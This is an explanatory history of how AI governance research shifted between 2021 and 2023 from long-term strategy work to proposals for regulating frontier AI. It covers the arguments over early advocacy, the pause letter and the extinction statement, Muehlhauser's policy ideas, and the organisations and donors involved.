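# The shift from long-term AI governance to frontier AI regulation, 2021 to 2023

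## The field in 2021 and the events of the next two years

AI governance covers the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions, public and private, that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. In 2021 a small group of researchers in the field studied a kind of AI that did not yet exist and would change society about as much as the industrial revolution had. They wrote mostly for one another and largely refrained from proposing laws. By the end of 2023 many of the same people and organisations were proposing rules for the most capable models then in development, and governments had adopted versions of several of these rules.

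### The terms

The definition of AI governance above is close to the one in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, in which Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, described the work it had funded in the field. The definition is broad enough to cover both the European Union's AI Act and a company's private rule about which research results to publish.

Long-term AI governance is the part of AI governance work motivated by AI's effects on the very long-term future. Many sources call it "longtermist AI governance", after longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. It often covers the same subjects as other AI governance work but differs in motive. A study of how to check that an AI system will behave reliably is long-term AI governance if the author wrote it with the next century in mind, but an identical study by a defence analyst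 worried about next year's procurement is not. The label never excluded present technology. *A summary of current work in AI governance*, a post from June 2023, quotes Matthijs Maas's definition, which includes "existing and future AI systems" as long as the aim is a good outcome in the long run.

The future system at the centre of most of this work had a name, transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Because that leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed version, under which any one of these would be enough:

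- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of total wages, at about the cost of human workers.
- A technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to drive the transition itself.

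He put the chance of this happening within 20 years at 10% or more. The definition does not require a machine with the full range of human abilities. For example, Open Philanthropy would count a few narrow systems as transformative if they automated key parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and so became the main cause of an accidental large-scale war. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some writers apply the term to changes on the scale of electricity or the combustion engine, a much lower bar than either definition sets. The term was still in use in 2025, when Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, announced in its *AI Program Update* that its AI programme's new name was "Navigating Transformative AI".

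The other two terms describe things that already existed in 2021. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) coined "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Before such models, a team that wanted software to sort legal documents and another that wanted to answer customers' questions would each have built their own model. With a foundation model, both teams start from the same one and either train it a little further on their own examples or describe the task to it in words. BERT, a language model that helped produce Google's search results, was an early example.

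A large language model is the most familiar kind of foundation model. Its developers train it on a huge body of text to predict a missing word or, in the models that matter most here, the next word. The correct word is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data by hand, and training can be done on a very large scale. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 could perform many tasks passably from a written instruction alone, though the company had not trained it for those tasks or anticipated that it would work this way.

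Bommasani and colleagues saw two difficulties with foundation models that bear on regulation. Every product built on a foundation model inherits the model's defects. The model's social effects are also harder to reason about than those of a particular system with particular users, because other people may adapt the model to uses its developer never thought of. Regulators therefore can't base rules for the model on a specified purpose, as they can for medical software.

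### Sixty people and a spectrum

In January 2022 Sam Clarke, who worked in AI governance, wrote an overview of the field for newcomers. He guessed, without a head count, that around 60 people were working on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. The organisations he listed are a poor guide to the number because, as one reader pointed out in the comments, people with that motive were a minority at some of them, including the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI.

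Clarke arranged the work along a spectrum from foundational to applied. Strategy research, at the foundational end, looks for high-level goals that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome if achieved. Tactics research looks for plans to reach those goals, such as the "windfall clause", a scheme to spread the gains from AI widely and so weaken the incentive to race for them. Policy development turns a plan into a recommendation that an official could act on, including the exact request and its wording. Advocates then work out who should make the request, to whom and when, and civil servants or company staff carry out the policy. Field-building runs alongside all of this and consists of the fellowships and courses that bring new people in.

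At the foundational end, a researcher might try to estimate how much computation the human brain performs. The estimate helps indicate how much computing power a machine might need to match the brain, and so when transformative AI could arrive. That date affects what everyone else should do. If the technology is close, slowly training a large generation of experts is a poor plan because they will be ready too late. If it is very far off, the whole field probably deserves less effort than other problems. The project is narrow and technical, its results go to other researchers, and it doesn't require anyone to recommend a specific law.

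At the applied end of the field, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made proposals specific enough for a government to accept or reject. Its report *Future Proof* called for a commitment not to build AI into the command, control and communication systems for nuclear weapons. Most of the labour in such work goes into drafting and into meetings to find out who has the authority, what they care about, and what the other parties will want. Drafting takes care because, as Clarke observed, one subtle loophole can make a regulation useless.

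Clarke expected ideas to move mostly from research to policy, with some lessons from policy informing research. A commenter on the overview did not believe that any idea in AI governance had yet gone from strategy research to implementation, and asked for examples from climate policy or nuclear risk to learn from. Open Philanthropy had an example from nuclear risk. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, two American foundations funded a task force on its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and his co-authors presented the task force's report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter had helped draft, to fund securing and dismantling the arsenal. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy added that it was not comparing AI to loose warheads, only showing how much one piece of technology governance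 could achieve.

The comparison is too favorable to the AI researchers of 2021 in one respect, because Carter knew what he wanted Congress to do. Muehlhauser (2021) reported in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, after hundreds of hours of talking to veterans of the field, that even they agreed on very little about which policies would help. Clarke advised that policy work should mostly stick to general ideas for the time being, and he warned against measures that might constrain later policymakers.

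### ChatGPT and GPT-4

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a web chatbot free to anyone with an account. OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman called it an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. TIME later reported that it had more than a million users within five days.

The technology behind ChatGPT was less new than its reception suggests. OpenAI (2022) explained that the chatbot came from a language model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. The company then trained it for conversation. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model on them. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message. OpenAI used those rankings to build a second model that scored answers, and used the scores to train the chatbot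 to give the kind of answer people preferred. The first weakness OpenAI listed in its announcement was that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense. For anyone who had followed GPT-3, the larger change in November 2022 was in who could try such a model, including legislators, who until then would have had to rely on researchers' accounts of what it could do.

GPT-4, which OpenAI announced on 14 March 2023, also brought a change in capability. It accepted images as well as text, though at first the public could use only text input. OpenAI's *GPT-4* reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar examination, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a minority of the exam problems had appeared in the training data, although OpenAI considered the results representative. The announcement also acknowledged that GPT-4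 still made up facts and could fail at simple reasoning.

It also reported that OpenAI had brought in more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to try to remove dangerous behaviour from the model before release. OpenAI had also predicted GPT-4's final "loss", the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce, by extrapolating from models that used as little as one ten-thousandth of the computing power. But some abilities remained hard to foresee, so a developer could know roughly how well its next model would predict text without knowing everything the model would be able to do.

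### What the shift consisted of

Researchers first changed what they studied, turning from transformative AI, whose design and arrival date no one knew, to the next generation of models from a handful of known companies. They wrote fewer papers on how soon or how suddenly advanced AI might come, and more draft rules setting out who must do what before releasing a model. Because such rules are useful mainly to people who can adopt or influence them, the work went increasingly to governments. None of these activities was new in 2023, but they took up a larger share of the field's effort. Clarke's spectrum had already included applied work, and he could point to several organisations that had commented on the EU's AI Act. Some of the vocabulary changed too. *A summary of current work in AI governance* remarked that "long-term" makes the decisions sound far away, and gave "governance of advanced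 AI systems" as another name for the field. In its view, the most important decisions were still being made inside the AI companies.

### Timeline, April 2021 to December 2023

*Europe fit for the Digital Age* (European Commission, 2021) announced what the Commission called the first legal framework on AI 19 months before ChatGPT was released. That proposal is the first entry in the table. The last is the agreement on the AI Act, which negotiators reached on the night of 8 December 2023, at the end of a 37-hour session. *The European AI Act is here!* (Breton, 2023) gives that date, though some accounts give 9 December.

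| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act. |
| 4 October 2022 | The White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 6 December 2022 | The EU's member states announce their common position on the AI Act. |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4. |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. |
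| 29 March 2023 | The British government publishes a white paper on AI regulation. |
| 30 May 2023 | Heads of AI companies and hundreds of researchers sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its amendments to the AI Act. |
| 6 July 2023 | Researchers from companies, universities and think tanks publish a proposal for regulating "frontier AI". |
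| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House. |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI. |
| 1 November 2023 | The first AI Safety Summit opens at Bletchley Park in England. |
| 8 December 2023 | EU negotiators reach provisional agreement on the AI Act. |

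## The case against early policy advocacy, and why it was abandoned

Researchers who held back from proposing laws in 2021 had an argument that was already at least four years old. The argument was that nobody knew which policies would help, and a law passed too early would be hard to undo and could block a better one. Clumsy advocates might also lose the trust of officials, or attract attention that sped up a race between companies or countries. Researchers would therefore do better to build knowledge, careers and reputations, and to act once the important decisions came up.

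### The premises

Carrick Flynn (2017), in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, described "a wide consensus" against proposing concrete policy prematurely. Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, was explaining to would-be recruits why most of them could not contribute directly yet. He thought it was unclear whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether a government should set up a national AI laboratory, and whether it should make developers strictly liable for accidents. For many such policies, he was unsure even whether they would do good or harm.

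In an endnote he listed views that thoughtful people had defended to him, at least tentatively. They included the views that openness, antitrust law and government regulation might be bad, and that invasive surveillance, corporate concentration and weaker cybersecurity might be good. Strict enforcement of competition law, for example, keeps one firm from dominating AI but may also stop rivals from agreeing on safety measures. An advocate who can't tell which effect is larger doesn't know whether to ask for more enforcement or less.

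The second premise was that early choices are difficult to reverse. Flynn pointed out that it is hard for advocates to get a law passed that is the exact opposite of one they recently lobbied for, and that it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop it.

A simple calculation shows how these two premises work together. Suppose a law has probability p of turning out well, with benefit B, and otherwise does irreversible harm H. Passing it now is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average. If researchers instead wait, find out whether the law is good and back it only if it is, the delay reduces the benefit by c. Waiting is then worth p(B − c) on average, which is better when (1 − p)H is larger than pc. With a 60% chance of success, a benefit and a harm of 10 each, and a delay that reduces the benefit by 2, acting now is worth 2 and waiting is worth 4.8. But waiting loses its advantage if legislators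 can easily repeal a bad law, if the research yields no new information, or if someone else legislates in the meantime.

The worry about attention and credibility was vaguer. Flynn raised the possibility in the endnote that drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad. *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, careers advice posted in November 2021, recommended spending the first few years learning and meeting people "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". It referred readers to the unilateralist's curse: when each member of a group can take a risky step alone, the most optimistic member may take it even if everyone else judges it harmful.

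Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020) had the most developed answer to what people should do while they waited. Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the same Oxford institute. He took the international control of AI as his example and predicted that any plan drafted many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail". His evidence was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race. But the outcome depended on bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, and the quirks of a few officials, none of which Wells could have planned for.

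Dafoe still wanted people to practise planning, because they would learn from it. He guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than the written results, such as the researchers' competence, connections and authority with decision-makers. GovAI similarly described much of the field's work as preparation for a "constitutional moment" in which people could create long-lasting institutions.

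Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance, turned the argument into an account of why he could not spend his budget. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* he named three bottlenecks:

- Few people shared the concern with the very long term. He put the number at a few thousand worldwide, and far fewer had the skills for this work.
- Nobody had enough strategic clarity, meaning knowledge of which intermediate goals (nearer aims, such as a particular policy) would do more good than harm.
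- It was hard to design research that would supply this clarity if the people doing it did not think about AI from the same long-term perspective.

Each bottleneck made the others worse. If Open Philanthropy had known of a good policy, it could have paid people to pursue it whatever their motives, and if it had known how to write the assignment, it could have paid outsiders to look for one. Because it knew neither, it had to rely on the few thousand people. They also disagreed about a more basic question than policy, which was whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. Without an answer, it is hard to judge any rule that slows developers down.

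Muehlhauser advised readers to build credibility over years of service and to plan for a possible "AI crunch time", when people would make the most important decisions. If crunch time came before 2100, he expected it to begin between 2025 and 2060 and to last 2 to 15 years.

The caution had exceptions. Muehlhauser thought a few goals were clearly worth pursuing, including some lines of technical safety research. Flynn was willing to advise governments to fund safety research, commit to the common good and avoid arms races. He also tentatively suggested joint research projects between governments in neutral countries, but Miles Brundage, commenting on the draft, warned that a big new project might leak information and politicise the subject.

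### Objections before ChatGPT

A commenter on Flynn's post agreed with most of it but disputed the consensus on waiting. The commenter argued that confidence in any recommendation would always be fairly low, so more research might not be worthwhile. Delay could also do harm, as it had when people died before governments set sanitary standards. Most importantly, other actors would not wait. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and people who gain a hearing early tend to keep it. If early choices are hard to reverse, the commenter reasoned, staying silent could turn out worse than making a mistake. This objection was good in 2017 and had grown stronger by April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed".

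A reader of Muehlhauser's post doubted that anyone had seriously attempted the research he called so hard, because the reader had not seen the first step they would have expected, such as a list of plausible intermediate goals.

By 2022 the dispute was also about money. That August, Sam Hilton, who had worked on policy in and around the British Parliament, complained that the Long-Term Future Fund seemed reluctant to support policy projects and did not make this clear to applicants. The fund was a significant source of smaller grants for projects motivated by the long-term future. One reply linked to *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, so advice written largely for people choosing careers seems to have become part of the argument about grants too. If funders did hold back because too little was known about which policies were workable, they made this harder to learn, since people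 find out partly by drafting policies and taking them to officials.

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, went further in a December 2022 essay on slowing down AI. She thought people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed this option too quickly as impossible or too radical. Societies had held back other technologies with obvious uses, such as human cloning, and early genetic engineers had organised a moratorium on some of their experiments. Grace also questioned whether countries and companies were bound to race. If the winner is likely to die along with everyone else, racing is a mistake even for someone who cares only about winning, and it may be possible to persuade a rival of that.

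Her examples establish that restraint is possible, but not which AI law would produce it. Her essay therefore left it uncertain whether policy advocacy would help or do harm, though it weakened the excuse for not looking into the question.

### A survey of the field

In October and November 2022 the think tank Rethink Priorities asked the field directly, in a project that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Räuker and Aird (2023), in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, reported that they had written to 229 people whom they believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and that 107 had answered, or 47%. They put several questions to them:

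- What is your "theory of victory", the main high-level plan by which humanity could manage transformative AI well?
- How would you feel about funding going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals?
- Which other goals would you add?
- How likely is an existential catastrophe from AI?
- When do you expect transformative AI?

The field now had the list of goals that the reader in 2021 had lacked, though not necessarily more agreement. The public post about the opinion survey left out the results, which Räuker and Aird kept in a separate folder with a policy on sharing. Readers had to request access until July 2023, when Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link. He explained that his sense of the risks and benefits had changed, and that they had apparently also reached the limit on how many people they could share it with individually.

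A single round of questions could measure agreement but not whether it was growing. The closest thing to an earlier measurement was Muehlhauser's impression from his conversations that consensus might even be shrinking, perhaps because more veterans meant more views. Agreement also would not have settled which goals were good. Muehlhauser thought consensus would probably accompany strategic clarity, but said that Open Philanthropy did not need experts to agree before it spent large sums.

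The survey's timing was also unlucky, since it closed around when ChatGPT was released. A co-author later commented under Rethink Priorities' post that events since then had opened "various policy windows" and that readers might notice odd omissions.

There is firmer evidence of agreement on the narrower subject of what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the range of human abilities) should do. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, summarises a study that GovAI researchers published in May 2023. The researchers put 50 statements on this subject to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Support reached 98% for several practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities, audits by outsiders and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour before release.

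These were recommendations to companies, and a person can want a company to run a test without wanting a law that requires it. The full paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), described a simple model of how company practices become law. Companies first try out different practices, the best ones spread, standards bodies write them down, and legislators turn the standards into law. This sequence partly avoided the old problem, since a company can drop a bad practice more easily than a parliament can repeal a bad law. In reality, according to the paper, the steps often happen at the same time.

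### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

In April 2023 Muehlhauser quoted his own earlier sentence about the difficulty of knowing which goals would clearly help, wrote that "much has changed since then", and published twelve ideas for policy in the United States:

1. Control the export of frontier models, which he defined by general capability or by the amount of computing power used in training.
2. Require security features on the most advanced chips, so that authorities can check compliance or limit use.
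3. Track those chips and license anyone who brings large numbers of them together.
4. Track the development of frontier models and require a licence for it.
5. Impose strict information security on such models, including during training.
6. Require safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor.
7. Fund specific kinds of research on making models safe, understanding their inner workings and evaluating them.
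8. Fund research on defensive information security.
9. Protect companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety and security, within narrow limits.
10. Require developers to report certain incidents, as airlines do.
11. Clarify developers' liability for concrete harms.
12. Create ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly, such as a power switch with no network connection.

Several of Muehlhauser's proposals answer questions that Flynn had left open. Flynn had not known whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. Muehlhauser now wanted clear liability, although he did not specify strict liability. He also proposed an antitrust compromise that would let rivals cooperate on safety while keeping the basic goals of competition law.

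He kept much of the old argument in his caveats. He wrote that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that, as far as he knew, none was detailed enough to implement immediately. Many experts opposed each of them, and any could turn out to be "net-negative" even if his picture of the situation was right. He was still unsure whether the policies would help or harm, but he now had a tentative opinion, where he had previously reported that the field lacked one. In 2021 he had been looking for goals that were robustly good, whereas he now accepted policies that would reduce risk "in expectation", meaning on average across possible outcomes. He did not discuss how hard it would be to repeal a law that failed.

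His account of the circumstances had changed more. Recent advances had led many people to ask him for policy ideas, and he noted that the political landscape can shift "rapidly and unexpectedly". His other reason was that, although he believed the United States generally regulates too much, he thought ambitious regulation was justified when half the experts on a technology see a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

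### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Muehlhauser was writing for readers who followed the field, but others had already taken the subject to the general public. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, issued the open letter of 22 March 2023. The letter's signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

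The letter also proposed that governments create new regulators, track the most capable systems and large stocks of computing power, impose liability for harm, and fund safety research. Much of this reappeared in Muehlhauser's list a few weeks later. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the techniques behind modern AI, signed the letter, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the leading companies did not pause.

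On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, who had signed the March letter, signed this statement too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had just left Google. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, though none of them had signed the March letter.

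They could do so partly because the statement didn't specify a law, a deadline or who had to act. People who disagreed about every item on Muehlhauser's list could sign it, and for the same reason it did nothing to show which items were good. It did end the case for keeping quiet, because once the companies' own chief executives were discussing extinction in public, researchers could no longer keep the subject out of politics by not mentioning it.

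Rethink Priorities polled the American public on both initiatives and found it receptive. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) covered support for a pause and for regulation, and the organisation summarised its overall finding in the title *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*. When it studied why some people disagreed with the extinction statement, 23% of respondents rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them thought it might pose other risks.

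### Refuted or overtaken

The case against early advocacy was abandoned because people stopped assuming that little would be lost by waiting. Nobody in these two years showed that it was wrong to be uncertain whether a policy would help or harm, and the most prominent advocate of patience repeated that uncertainty in the post where he stopped advocating patience. In the calculation above, waiting was worth more because a good law would still be available later, with little lost to the delay. If officials are going to legislate this year with or without advice, the chance may be gone next year. Waiting would then lose the law's whole benefit, so it makes sense to back any law that looks good on average. Muehlhauser's standard in April 2023 was much the same.

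Governments were also seeking advice on AI before ChatGPT was released. *AI policy ideas*, a reading list from July 2023, includes replies to several government requests. In 2022, GovAI responded to a British review of computing capacity and to the American standards agency NIST, which was preparing guidance on AI risk. As early as 2019, it advised a United Nations panel with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The events of 2023 made the demand much larger and harder to ignore, but even in 2021 governments were not waiting for researchers to be ready.

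The other weakness was that waiting had not produced the knowledge that was supposed to justify it. Flynn expected research to lead to concrete recommendations, after which the "floodgates" would open. Four years later, Muehlhauser wrote that several people, including himself, had tried to do this research, but he was not sure the field had much more clarity than before. Waiting another four years might not have produced much more either.

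On the whole, demand from governments overtook the argument against early advocacy, and the 2017 commenter was largely right that rivals would not wait. The advice to prepare holds up better than that argument. Flynn had warned that the window for mobilising might be very narrow, and Muehlhauser had told people to become credible before a crunch time that he thought could start as early as 2025. When people asked for ideas in the spring of 2023, Muehlhauser had twelve to offer, though experts had only begun to draft the details of most of them.

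## Who led the change: organizations, people and money

Muehlhauser's twelve ideas still needed drafting. Most of the organisations that took on this kind of work in 2023 were very young or had recently changed their name, home or purpose, and many of their founders knew one another. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, the main donors behind Open Philanthropy, paid for a large part of the work.

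### Research institutes

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 because its director, Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind. The university would not let him hold both positions, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment there. GovAI explained in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* that it had already been considering becoming a non-profit, which would have lower overheads, and that most of its members already worked elsewhere. It became independent that June, with Dafoe as co-leader.

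A commenter asked how GovAI, which was co-led by a DeepMind employee, could freely study the regulation of AI companies, since such rules might lower the share price of DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. GovAI's representative replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the decision, and that none of industry, government or academia would have a majority on the board. GovAI's turn towards policy began well before ChatGPT. The representative said that most of its research had been foundational and had seldom taken a position on whether to regulate more or less, but that over the previous year or two it had produced more work with fairly concrete advice, partly because policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI.

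Rethink Priorities made the shift later and faster than some other organisations. In the autumn of 2022, its researchers were still asking others in the field for theories of victory. By the following summer, their team had compiled a searchable database of AI policy ideas for practitioners, and that autumn the team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, dated the institute's first research to late September. One of its teams worked on questions such as how to set up an agency to regulate advanced AI, according to IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Another studied American export controls on computing hardware, and a third worked on China and international agreements. IAPS refused money from for-profit organisations.

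The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) began at Harvard Law School as the Legal Priorities Project, whose founders wanted to find out which legal research would do the most good. They announced it in August 2020 and published a research agenda in January 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good with their money and careers. The project originally aimed to reduce existential risk and help future generations flourish. After studying pandemics and the design of institutions, its researchers narrowed their work to AI and changed the name. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* now gives the mission as "security, welfare, and the rule of law", and describes turning "vague wish lists into concrete text".

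Epoch, now Epoch AI, supplied data more than proposals. Its seven founders announced it in June 2022 to study trends in machine learning and forecast transformative AI, and it had 13 staff by early 2023. It grew quickly partly because Rethink Priorities, an established charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving its donations and handling its administration. Rethink Priorities did the same for IAPS and for Apollo Research, a model-testing group that Epoch co-founder Marius Hobbhahn helped start in 2023.

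### Advisers, testers and campaigners

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, formerly Alpenglow, worked directly with officials. Its founders thought immediate political issues kept distracting policymakers from long-term ones. *Future Proof*, by Ord, Mercer and colleagues, appeared in June 2021, when the pandemic had made extreme risks easier to discuss. It covered biological threats as well as AI, and included a costed plan timed for the British government's next spending review.

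The Horizon Institute for Public Service finds specialists in AI and biotechnology, trains them, and pays their salaries while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington. Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023).

Two other new organisations tested models. Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI, left to found the Alignment Research Center. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before its release and became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023. Apollo Research focused on testing whether models deceive their users.

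The campaigners broke most clearly with the habits of 2021. The Center for AI Safety, founded in 2022, organised the extinction statement and had registered its first federal lobbyist by October 2023. The Center for AI Policy, founded in 2023, wanted strict licensing, limits on open-source models, and civil and criminal liability for developers. PauseAI and ControlAI also started that year and took their case to the public. In 2024 ControlAI proposed a 20-year pause in *A Narrow Path*, compared with the six months requested in the open letter of March 2023. Campos and Schiff studied the donors and organisations concerned with extreme risks from AI in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, and described the activist side as very small and made up overwhelmingly of experts.

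### The 24 authors of July 2023

One document offers a way to see who was leading. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed safety standards and government oversight for the most capable models. By the employer that each author listed first, the 24 authors divide as follows:

| Type of employer | Authors |
|---|---|
| Research institutes and think tanks | 9 |
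| AI and technology companies | 7 |
| Universities | 6 |
| Law firm | 2 |

Of the 24 authors, three were from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Microsoft and one from Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. Two of the academics also had ties to OpenAI. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto also listed it as an affiliation, and Yonadav Shavit of Harvard contributed as an OpenAI contractor. Including them, nine authors had a company connection. Four of the 24 listed GovAI among their affiliations, and none listed a government, Anthropic or Meta.

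Company employees had a larger role in the paper than the totals suggest. According to the paper's note on contributions, the three people with the largest role contributed writing, research and convening as well as setting its direction. They were Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, a company that the proposed rules would cover. Another three, from Google DeepMind, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, edited the paper and helped set its direction. Some of the remaining 18 may only have given detailed comments or attended a workshop. According to the note, the authors and their employers did not necessarily endorse every claim.

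Counting employers also doesn't show how often people moved between them. Anderljung, Leung and Jess Whittlestone, all among the first six authors, had written *Future Proof* with eight others two years earlier. O'Keefe had helped start the Legal Priorities Project, and he later left OpenAI to become LawAI's director of research. Authors from companies and authors from institutes therefore often had much the same background, which makes it hard to say whether the companies persuaded the researchers or the researchers took their ideas into the companies. The count also doesn't show who funded the institutes. At least four of the nine institute authors worked for GovAI or the Center for a New American Security, both of which had received money from Open Philanthropy.

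### The money

By 2023, Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million to reduce risks from AI, according to Campos and Schiff. That total covers technical research and training as well as policy. The grants below went to organisations that took part in the policy debate. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University, and RAND is a much older research organisation that advises the American government. The figures for GovAI and Epoch come from the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* and Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*.

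| Recipient | Open Philanthropy's grants | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million and $42 million | 2019 and 2021 | Politico |
| GovAI | nearly $3 million | total by July 2022 | EA Forum |
| Horizon fellows | nearly $3 million | 2022 | Politico |
| Rethink Priorities, for AI governance | $2.7 million | 2022 | Matsakis |
| Epoch | $1.96 million | total by early 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | late 2022 | Politico |
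| RAND, for AI | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Politico |
| RAND, for biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 | Politico |
| IAPS | $828,049, following earlier support of $2.9 million | April 2024 | Open Philanthropy |

The largest sums went to CSET before ChatGPT existed. Its $97 million is more than eight times the combined total in the table for GovAI, Rethink Priorities, Epoch and IAPS. Open Philanthropy was funding general expertise in Washington when, by Muehlhauser's account, it did not know which policies to support. This fits the older strategy of building credibility first, and it meant that Open Philanthropy already had experienced grantees there when legislators wanted advice. CSET acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor but told Politico that it kept full control of its research and recommendations.

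The field had a few other donors. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had given the Centre for Long-Term Resilience more than $2.8 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly looked likely to become a major donor. FTX collapsed in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. The staff of his FTX Future Fund resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

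Campos and Schiff cite the FTX scandal as an example of the danger of relying on a few rich donors. It also left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy just as demand for policy work rose. Rethink Priorities found it harder to raise money in 2023, though FTX may not have been the only reason. The scandal also gave some people a reason to distance themselves from effective altruism. Daniel Colson, who had once helped organise the movement's student groups, launched the AI Policy Institute in August 2023 with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Matsakis reported that Colson had recently tried to dissociate himself from the movement, and that his institute had already met two dozen lawmakers.

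### Did a few donors buy influence?

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such placements.

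Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest and argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Muehlhauser sat on the company's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that legislators would neglect bias and privacy and that licensing would entrench the largest companies.

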